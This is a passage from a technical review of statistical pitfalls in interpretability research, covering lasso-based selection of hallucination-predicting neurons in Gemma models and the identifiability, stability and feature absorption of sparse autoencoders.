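| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 9 | 0.735 | 4 |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 8 | 0.955 | 7 |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 4 | 0.612 | 2 |

Cavus and colleagues add that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different quantities. The original gaps they cite, such as 0.149 for TriviaQA, are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Their own gaps are the AUROC minus 0.5. Their balanced accuracy on TriviaQA was 71.2%, lower than the 76.9% accuracy that Gao and colleagues report for the same model, though the test sets differ.

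The first three diagnostics test whether other neurons could have been selected instead. For TriviaQA, the team applied them to a second run, which selected ten neurons.

| Gemma 3 4B | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Bootstrap Jaccard overlap | Also at the top under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

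**Correlation.** Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the lasso left out. Chance can't easily explain this, since with 2,000 independent rows the largest chance correlation among 348,160 neurons is about 0.11. But the audit doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons correlate this strongly with another neuron. If most do, the figure describes the network in general and doesn't show that the lasso tends to select neurons from correlated groups.

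The irrepresentable condition can hold even when a correlation is above 0.7. For example, it can hold when only one neuron is relevant and another is almost perfectly correlated with it. The diagnostic identifies neurons that have possible substitutes, but it can't show whether the lasso would pick the right one with enough data.

**Resampling.** The team refitted the classifier to five bootstrap samples and averaged the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists. They treat values below 0.7 as a warning, and all three datasets fall below that limit. The limit is very strict for lists this short, since two lists of four neurons that differ in one neuron have an overlap of only 3/5. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share between six and seven neurons, which is far more agreement than Ein-Dor and colleagues found between gene signatures. The figures are also imprecise, because five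 resamples give only ten pairs of lists to average.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi ran 60 experiments with five random seeds each and found an average overlap of 0.467, similar to the audit's. They take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. But the lasso normally has a single solution, so a new seed shouldn't change the list unless it also changes the data or the solver stops too early. If the solver stopped too early, running it longer would fix the problem.

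**Refitting with an L2 penalty.** Cavus and colleagues also refitted the classifier with a squared (L2) penalty and took the 22 top-ranked neurons, the same number the lasso had selected. Only 3 neurons were in both sets. This disagreement is a sign that the neurons are correlated, because a linear regression would rank uncorrelated neurons on the same scale in the same order under either penalty. It can arise even if the lasso has chosen well, because an L2 penalty ranks neurons with many near copies lower.

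This test is also strict, because a lasso neuron that ranked 30th out of 348,160 under the squared penalty would count as a miss. The lasso neurons' median rank under that penalty would be more informative. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection rules suggests that several different lists of neurons could predict almost equally well. The BERT study of AI-written text found the same kind of disagreement between two rules.

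**Suppression.** The fourth diagnostic compares switching off the selected neurons with switching off an equal number of random neurons in the same layers. The team used 500 questions for each condition and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons doubled |
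|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 46.7 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones. Their significance test doesn't support this, because it compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell 2.4 points when the selected neurons were suppressed and 1.4 points when random ones were. The one-point difference is five questions out of 500, and the audit reports no test of it. The difference is larger on BioASQ, but mainly because accuracy rose when the random neurons were suppressed.

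It is also unclear what the hypothesis predicts here. If the neurons cause hallucination, one might expect suppressing them to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. If they make the model more willing to answer, suppressing them could lower accuracy by causing refusals, which the audit scores as wrong. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, so this experiment doesn't repeat theirs. The audit team also didn't check whether suppression damaged other abilities, and they name that check as the most important next step.

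**Overlap between datasets.** In Gemma 3 4B, the lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The TriviaQA list for Gemma and the BioASQ list for MedGemma shared three. One of these, neuron 4,146 in layer 16, was also one of the four shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma. Sharing four neurons by chance would be almost impossible if every neuron were equally likely to be selected. But neurons with large and variable outputs may be easier to select whatever the label is. Running the same selection on an unrelated label, such as whether the question mentions a person, would show how often lists share neurons for that reason.

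Classifiers transferred between datasets better than the overlap in their neuron lists would suggest. A classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the lists for the two datasets had no neuron in common. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, and this transfer is stronger evidence of redundancy than the correlations are.

Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer. Across five models and six subjects, their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different subjects involve different neurons. But their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, and they counted any wrong answer on these tasks as a hallucination. Poor transfer from trivia to code may only mean that the two kinds of error have little in common.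 A classifier can also fail to transfer when the same neurons matter in both subjects, because those neurons may need different weights in each.

### What ablation can settle

Interpretability researchers can answer much of this criticism because they don't have to rely on the regression. A doctor can't switch off 70 genes in a patient's tumour to see whether the prognosis changes, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that researchers can run any such experiment on a network, record every activation exactly and get results quickly. They therefore need the lasso only to find candidate neurons, and can test which ones matter by experiment. They can also easily improve imprecise results from 500 questions or five resamples.

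The reply is right that an intervention can succeed even if the irrepresentable condition fails. If switching off a set of neurons reliably changes the behaviour, and switching off comparable neurons doesn't, then that set matters under that intervention, however the researcher found it. But another set might have done as well. Suppose the lasso selected neuron A and left out neuron B, a near copy. The network could use these two neurons in at least four ways.

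| What later layers use | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Behaviour lost | No change | Behaviour lost |
| Only B | No change | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost |
| The sum of A and B | Half the effect lost | Half the effect lost | Behaviour lost |
| Either one is enough | No change | No change | Behaviour lost |

The regression is fitted to the same data in all four cases. A researcher who switched off A and compared the result with that of switching off random neurons would see an effect in the first and third cases, even though B matters just as much in the third. In the second and fourth cases, the researcher would see no effect and might conclude that the signal is never used.

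A researcher can tell these cases apart by switching off B. Neither the original study nor the audit included the corresponding control, which is to ablate unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this for future work. For each selected neuron, a researcher could take its closest unselected neighbour in the same layer, then suppress the selected neurons, the neighbours and both groups together on the same questions. If the neighbours have the same effect, the list is one of several that would have worked.

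The neighbours' contributions to the layer's output should also be similar in size to those of the chosen neurons. Random neurons often add very little to the output, so suppressing them may do less damage for that reason alone. The experiment would need more questions than the audit used. If 5% of answers changed between right and wrong across two conditions, about 4,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Running that many questions takes a modest amount of computing for a 4B model.

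There is evidence that networks contain many spare neurons. Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in an early layer of multilingual BERT to zero, and 200 to 300 in later layers, without changing the output in most of their settings. Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that track facts about people, such as occupation, and the model's answers got hardly any worse. Either other neurons took over or an earlier layer had already computed the fact. They also found neurons that respond to French text. Switching one off raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) but by only 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000).

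### Many circuits for one behaviour

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible set. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They called a circuit perfect if it still gave the right answers after they removed everything else.

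They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, 536 consistent ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that together compute XOR. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median total number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, probably because it left less spare capacity.

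Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the 85 circuits may represent fewer than 85 mechanisms. The test checks only whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. A researcher could also require that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, which would rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would leave only one.

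They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are far too large for anyone to list their circuits this way. They also perform far more tasks, which might leave room for fewer alternative circuits. But the result shows that when one set of neurons passes a perfect causal test, thousands of others may pass it too.

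Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is only meant to predict or control behaviour. By that standard, H-Neurons could be useful for detecting false answers even if other neurons would work equally well. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to remove a behaviour, because the neurons left out of the list could sustain it. It also matters for the claim that hallucination is located in a few particular neurons, which neither the original study nor the audit has established.

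## Sparse autoencoders as lasso problems

A sparse autoencoder can fail in more ways than a regression on neurons, because its latents are learned in a second round of training while neurons are already part of the network. The lasso may select the wrong directions to describe an activation, even when the dictionary is correct. The encoder may also fail to find the lasso solution, and the dictionary may lack the right directions.

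### Angles between directions

Suppose the dictionary is correct. The ideal latents for an activation are then a lasso solution with the dictionary directions as predictors, so the irrepresentable condition becomes a condition on the angles between directions. Latents can't be negative, so all the signs are positive and only a large positive total does harm. If all directions have length 1 and $S$ is the set of truly active latents, the condition is

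$$d_j^\top D_S\,(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\mathbf 1\le 1\quad\text{for every inactive latent } j.$$

The set $S$ changes from token to token, so the condition can hold for one token and fail for the next.

Nobody can check every possible set, so signal-processing researchers use a cruder measure called mutual coherence. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, $\mu=\max_{i\neq j}|d_i^\top d_j|$. If $k$ latents are active, their overlaps with an inactive direction add up to at most $k\mu$. Overlaps among the active directions can inflate this by a factor of at most $1/(1-(k-1)\mu)$. The total therefore stays below 1 whenever

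$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

This is the regression guarantee that limited correlations to $1/(2s-1)$, solved for the number of relevant predictors.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't have a coherence of zero. Take $p$ directions in $n$ dimensions. The matrix $D^\top D$ has a diagonal that sums to $p$ but at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least $p^2/n$. The diagonal accounts for $p$ of that, and $p(p-1)$ off-diagonal entries share the rest. The largest cosine is at least the root of their average square:

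$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{p-n}{n(p-1)}}.$$

Engineers call this the Welch bound. For 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions it is 0.054, so the guarantee covers at most nine active latents, even for the best possible dictionary of this size. With random directions, the most similar pair would have a cosine of about 0.29, and the guarantee would cover only two active latents.

The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all the overlaps add up. Most cosines between random directions in 256 dimensions are around 0.06 in magnitude, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. Wainwright's formula for random predictors suggests that the lasso could typically identify about 17 active latents in the same random dictionary.

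### Does the condition have to fail?

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, states without proof that the irrepresentable condition is "necessarily violated" in overcomplete language-model dictionaries, which have more directions than dimensions. Overcompleteness alone doesn't imply a violation. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are overcomplete. If any two are active, the third points opposite to their sum and the total in the condition is −2, so the condition holds easily.

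The size of real dictionaries doesn't imply that the condition fails either. The largest dictionary in that paper has 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If those directions were random, the lasso could typically identify up to about 166 active latents, more than the roughly 32 to 128 used in the paper's experiments. If the condition fails there, it is because some inactive latents have directions close to those of active ones.

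Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured overlap only among latents that compete on the same input. Their encoders kept 40 latents per input, and they examined the 80 with the largest scores. They measured overlap as the average squared distance of the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$ from 1, which is zero if the latents' directions are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. For a TopK autoencoder trained on the language model Pythia-160M, it was 0.18, so the competing latents overlapped more than random directions would, but not dramatically.

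An average can hide one very close neighbour, and one is enough to break the condition. The claim may therefore be true for many tokens, especially in dictionaries with near-duplicates, but it isn't necessarily true. A researcher could check this for a given autoencoder by applying the formula to the sets of latents that actually occur and reporting the share of tokens that fail the condition.

### One pass through the encoder

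Unlike a lasso solver, an autoencoder's encoder scores each latent only once, regardless of which others will be active. Researchers call this amortised inference because training one function replaces solving a new problem for each token.

Suppose directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, a third direction $d_3$ has a cosine of 0.4 with each, and the activation is $d_1+0.5\,d_2$. The irrepresentable condition holds because the two cosines sum to 0.8, which is less than 1, so the lasso selects $d_1$ and $d_2$ at any λ below 0.5. An encoder that uses the dictionary directions as its weights gives $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.6. If it keeps the top two, it selects $d_1$ and $d_3$.

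Training can change the encoder's weights to cancel some overlaps, but not all of them when there are more latents than dimensions, because every score is a weighted sum of the same few coordinates. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that if two or more concepts can be active at once, such an encoder can't recover every sparse code that an ideal method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

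In a toy problem, 16 concepts shared eight dimensions and three were active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, solving a separate problem for each input gave codes that correlated over 10% better with the true ones than the autoencoder's. On GPT-2, adding a hidden layer to the encoder cut the normalised reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051 with about 40 active latents, and the latents were about as interpretable as those from the encoder without it. The toy problem is far more crowded than a real network, so the GPT-2 result better indicates the size of the gap.

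Matching pursuit is an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the direction with the largest score, subtracts that direction's contribution from the activation, and scores all directions again on what remains. In the example, it picks $d_1$ first, which leaves $0.5\,d_2$. The second and third directions now score 0.5 and 0.2, so it correctly picks $d_2$ next.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into an autoencoder's encoder. They tested it on a tree of 20 artificial concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed children with their parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, separated parents from children but made siblings point away from one another. The matching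 pursuit autoencoder recovered the structure both between and within levels when siblings were at most moderately similar, but failed when they were very similar.

On four image models, it also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. Its full dictionary was more coherent than theirs, but the latents it used together overlapped less. The lower overlap comes partly from the algorithm, which subtracts each chosen direction before choosing the next and so rarely picks a near copy. It is therefore weak evidence that the chosen latents are the right ones.

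Choosing directions one at a time can also go wrong at the first step. If the third direction has a cosine of 0.6 with each of the others and the activation is $d_1+d_2$, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.2, so matching pursuit wrongly picks the third direction first. The lasso failed on the same arrangement in the earlier worked example. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy method may miss the best overall combination and may be fragile under heavy noise.

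### When the dictionary is unknown

The lasso theorems don't cover learned dictionaries. Learning the dictionary makes the problem nonconvex, so different runs can end in different local minima. Researchers therefore ask when a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it up to the order of its latents.

*On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an autoencoder recovers the true concepts if it has enough latents and a sparse activation function such as ReLU or TopK, and if the concepts are extremely sparse. Extreme sparsity here means that an input that contains any concept almost always contains only one. The autoencoder in the proof uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no L1 penalty.

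They also call these conditions necessary, but support this only with examples, which show that recovery can fail when a condition isn't met, not that it must. The example for sparsity also contains an error. Three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). When the first two are active, the encoder recovers both, although they claim it fails. It does fail when all three are active, because the second and third cancel.

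Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the analysis to separate encoder and decoder weights and to crosscoders. When concepts are extremely sparse, a solution is optimal, up to a negligible error, if and only if it reconstructs each concept perfectly on its own. This doesn't guarantee that each concept has a matching latent, because two latents that always fire together could reconstruct a concept perfectly even if neither matches it.

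Nelson and colleagues ask when two autoencoders trained on the same data must agree, without assuming any true concepts. Their theorem requires low reconstruction error and nearly perpendicular directions among all the latents active on any two inputs. For every latent, some pairs of inputs must also share that latent and no other. The two autoencoders' dictionaries and codes then match except for order and sign, with a discrepancy that vanishes as the reconstruction error does.

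They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, a dictionary's four directions might run along the sloping edges of a square pyramid. Each pair of opposite edges adds up to the same vertical vector, so two autoencoders with this dictionary could describe the same activation with completely different latents and have the same lasso penalty.

### What changes with the random seed

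Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,072 were. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

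The cutoff is also lenient. A latent that combines two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for a latent that represents only one of them if only direction were compared.

Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, although the L1 penalty causes more shrinkage. Many unshared latents had good descriptions, but latents in partly random autoencoders often have them too.

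Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because it is based only on decoder directions and comes from a different model and dictionary size.

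The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Their descriptions mentioned word fragments more than three times as often. As a group, however, they occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that runs often divide the same region differently. The region has at least 450 effective dimensions out of 768, so some of the agreement between runs would occur by chance.

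They also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This resembles stability selection, but the runs differ only in their starting weights, not in their data. Because every run minimises the same objective, an error that the objective favours will reappear across runs and look stable.

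### A remedy that works better on artificial data

Nelson and colleagues tried to make autoencoders more stable by adding three changes, one after another, to a TopK design. They first allowed latents to take negative values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then penalised overlap among competing latents, and finally replaced the one-pass encoder with one that revises its output over five steps. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the latents that two runs activate on the same input, after matching the dictionaries, and the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M.

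| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) | Error on Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| With negative latents | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full remedy made two runs almost identical. Part of this gain comes from the design of the data, because the 4,096 true concepts could have negative strengths, which a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 nonnegative latents can't represent properly. On Pythia, allowing negative latents helped most. The full remedy reconstructed activations best but was slightly less stable than the original design. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step encoder is hard to train on real activations.

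They also kept the learned dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a stronger version of matching pursuit. With negative latents allowed, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914 on artificial data but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.398 on Pythia. The one-pass encoder clearly limited the overlap on the artificial data. On Pythia, the dictionaries probably differ in ways that a more careful solver reveals.

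### Absorption

Feature absorption, like that of the "city" latent that stayed inactive on Paris, also occurs in real language models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the team first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction.

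They reproduced this with four artificial concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four. When they made one concept occur only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the rarer concept's latent pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

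Let $u$ be the unit vector for "starts with S" and $v$ a perpendicular unit vector for "short", so the word's activation is $u+v$. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent along $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the activation exactly with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the L1 term favors combining them. The dictionary doesn't need a latent for $v$ alone because "short" always starts with S.

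The combined direction corresponds to $x_3$, the irrelevant predictor that resembled two relevant ones. Its cosines with $u$ and $v$ are both 0.71. They add up to 1.41, which exceeds 1, so the irrepresentable condition fails for the correct pair. Genetic data may contain such a predictor by chance, but training an autoencoder creates one, because a direction that overlaps with both concepts lowers the loss when they occur together.

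*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective, whatever the data. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction. A "labrador" latent that is active only when a "dog" latent is active is therefore unstable. Training can replace the "dog" latent with a latent for each breed, or restrict it to dogs that don't have a latent of their own. The second outcome is called absorption.

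In an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the training data, but violations did appear on French, German and computer code. Because the objective would remove nested latents anyway, their absence is not evidence that a network lacks nested concepts.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out absorption either. If "short" and "starts with S" had separate latents, any two inputs that shared the "short" latent would also share the "starts with S" latent, which violates the theorem's requirement for varied combinations. The absorbed dictionary doesn't have this problem, so every run could learn it.

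### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder can also mix concepts when it is allowed too few active latents per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial activations from five concepts with perpendicular directions. On average, two concepts were active at a time, and four of the concepts each tended to occur with the fifth. An autoencoder with two active latents per input learned all five directions. They then started another autoencoder at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the first four concepts each absorbed part of the fifth concept's direction. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents absorbed a negative part of its direction.

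Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a relevant predictor, the remaining predictors that correlate with it absorb part of its effect. Too high a penalty distorts the coefficients and the selection in an ordinary lasso but leaves the predictors unchanged, whereas in an autoencoder it also changes the directions, so lowering the penalty afterwards may not help. In a larger example with 11 concepts active on average, autoencoders that began with two active latents and slowly moved to 11 still had many wrong directions at the end, while those that began with 20 recovered.

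The problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. In the larger example, with only five active latents allowed, the learned dictionary had an error of 2.73 and the true one had 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at the same number of active latents, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions, which rises when latents mix the same concepts. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probes that used a few latents worked best near that point. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100, and there is reasonable evidence that this is too few. However, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer, and they recommend it mainly for ruling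 out numbers of active latents that are clearly too low.

If the best directions come from having about 200 latents active per token, that is more than the lasso could reliably identify. The limit from Wainwright's formula is about 106 for 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 random directions, the size of the Gemma dictionaries. With 200 active, it may be impossible to determine exactly which latents are active on a given token.

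### The adaptive elastic net autoencoder

Some latents never fire at all. Tang and colleagues give a simple example with two concepts and two latents, of which only one may be active at a time. If the first latent starts with the higher score for both concepts, the second never fires and so never receives a training signal. The first ends up pointing along a weighted average of the two concepts. (They call this absorption too, but it isn't the phenomenon that Chanin and colleagues describe.)

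Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to coherent dictionaries, in which a small change in the activation can change the lasso solution a lot. A one-pass encoder has trouble learning such an erratic function. Their design combines the elastic net's squared penalty, which makes the solution change more smoothly, with the adaptive lasso's weights:

$$\tfrac12\lVert a-Df-b\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_j w_j f_j+\lambda_2\lVert f\rVert^2,\qquad w_j\approx\left(\frac{\bar f_{\text{ref}}}{\bar f_j}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

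Here $\bar f_j$ is a running average of the latent's activation, and $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages over the most active latents. In the language-model experiments, γ was 0.5 and the weights had to stay between 0.01 and 10.

These weights are the same for every token, whereas the adaptive lasso's weights in a regression are fitted to one response. They therefore depend on how active a latent is overall, not on whether it belongs in the description of a particular activation. A latent for a rare concept gets a heavy penalty even on the few tokens where the concept is present. The paper also explains its results partly by a heavier penalty on highly active latents, but the formula gives those latents a lighter penalty.

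The high-coherence test used artificial activations made from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time and a typical cosine of about 0.9 between any two directions. If all the cosines were exactly 0.9, the irrepresentable condition would hold with a margin of less than 0.01, so small chance differences between directions can break it. With about 16 active latents, 97.7% of the TopK autoencoder's latents were dead, compared with 40.9% of the new design's. With about 32 active latents, 96.5% and 41.0% were dead, respectively. The new design also explained more of the variance, 51% compared with 47% with 16 active latents.

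The results on language models are less favourable.

| Model and active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, new design | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
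| Llama 3.1 8B, about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new design had fewer dead latents in five of the six comparisons and explained less variance in all six. On Llama with about 128 active latents, it had roughly three times as many working latents as TopK but left more than half of the variance unexplained. The comparison also disadvantages TopK, because TopK autoencoders normally rely on an extra loss to revive dead latents, and no model in the study used one.

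A latent that fires may still duplicate another, mix several concepts or miss half the cases of the concept it seems to represent, so having fewer dead latents doesn't prove that the live ones are correct. The main results of the high-coherence test are the number of dead latents and the variance explained. Since the test's 1,024 true directions are known, the number that each design recovered would be more informative.

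## Directions and the choice of coordinates

A description that is sparse in one set of coordinates may not be sparse in another. Rotating the coefficient vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, and the predictions are the same if the data are rotated too, but neither coefficient is zero. This is why a sparse autoencoder learns the coordinates it uses to describe activations.

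This rotation raises the lasso penalty from 1 to 1.41 but leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, because the ridge penalty depends only on the length of the vector. Ridge regression therefore makes the same predictions in any rotated coordinates, provided that the analyst doesn't standardise the predictors again afterwards, but the lasso's predictions can change. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors have least-squares estimates of 3 and 0.4, and λ = 1. For the last column of the table, the analyst rotates the data by 45 degrees, fits the model and rotates the coefficients back.

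| Method | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates, rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (1.5, 0.2) | (1.5, 0.2) |
| Lasso | (2, 0) | (1.59, 0.40) |

The lasso drops the second predictor only in the original coordinates.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed how much a method can gain from good coordinates. If a model with a few relevant predictors classifies well, lasso-penalised logistic regression can predict nearly as well with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of $p$. Any method whose predictions stay the same when the data are rotated can need a number of examples proportional to $p$, even if the label depends on one predictor and has no noise. Such a method treats all directions alike, so if it could learn "the label is 1 when $x_1$ exceeds a threshold" from a few examples, it could learn the same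 rule for every other direction from just as few, and a few examples can't distinguish that many rules.

In Ng's simulations with 100 examples and one relevant predictor, the lasso's error stayed low as the number of predictors rose to 1,000, while the error of ridge-penalised logistic regression rose close to that of random guessing. Ng's guarantee for the lasso covers how well it predicts, not whether it selects the right predictors, and it weakens as the number of relevant predictors grows. If the label depends equally on all coordinates, the lasso loses its advantage.

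### Neurons and the residual stream

Neurons are natural coordinates in one respect, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A rotation before the nonlinearity therefore changes what the layer computes.

The residual stream has no such coordinates, because layers access it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation. *ARO* (2026) explains that a transformer with a common type of normalisation computes exactly the same function if one applies the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a language model with 200 million parameters. The loss changed less than it does between training runs with different random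 seeds.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the choice of coordinates matters greatly in practice. They looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that preserve how it matches verbs to singular or plural subjects when all other units of the same kind are set to their average values. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs, even though those outputs are weighted sums of the neurons. With a better method of scoring units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity is the reason. If so, randomly rotating the neuron activations before selecting units should remove the advantage.

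Residual-stream coordinates are not completely arbitrary in practice. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirms on a small matrix problem that Adam depends on the coordinates. Rotating them changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change the solution found by ordinary gradient descent. A residual-stream coordinate can therefore stand out because of the training algorithm, even if it does not correspond to a concept. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a random rotation between the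 stream and the layers, the stream had no such outliers and the networks performed just as well.

### Studies that select residual-stream coordinates

Several of the studies described earlier, including the BERT study of AI-written text, select coordinates of this kind. BERT's normalisation multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by its own learned factor, so its coordinates are somewhat less arbitrary than those of most recent models. If a concept's direction is random relative to the coordinates, each of BERT's 768 coordinates per layer typically holds about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 4%, of the direction's length. Fifty coordinates chosen at random would together hold about a quarter of it.

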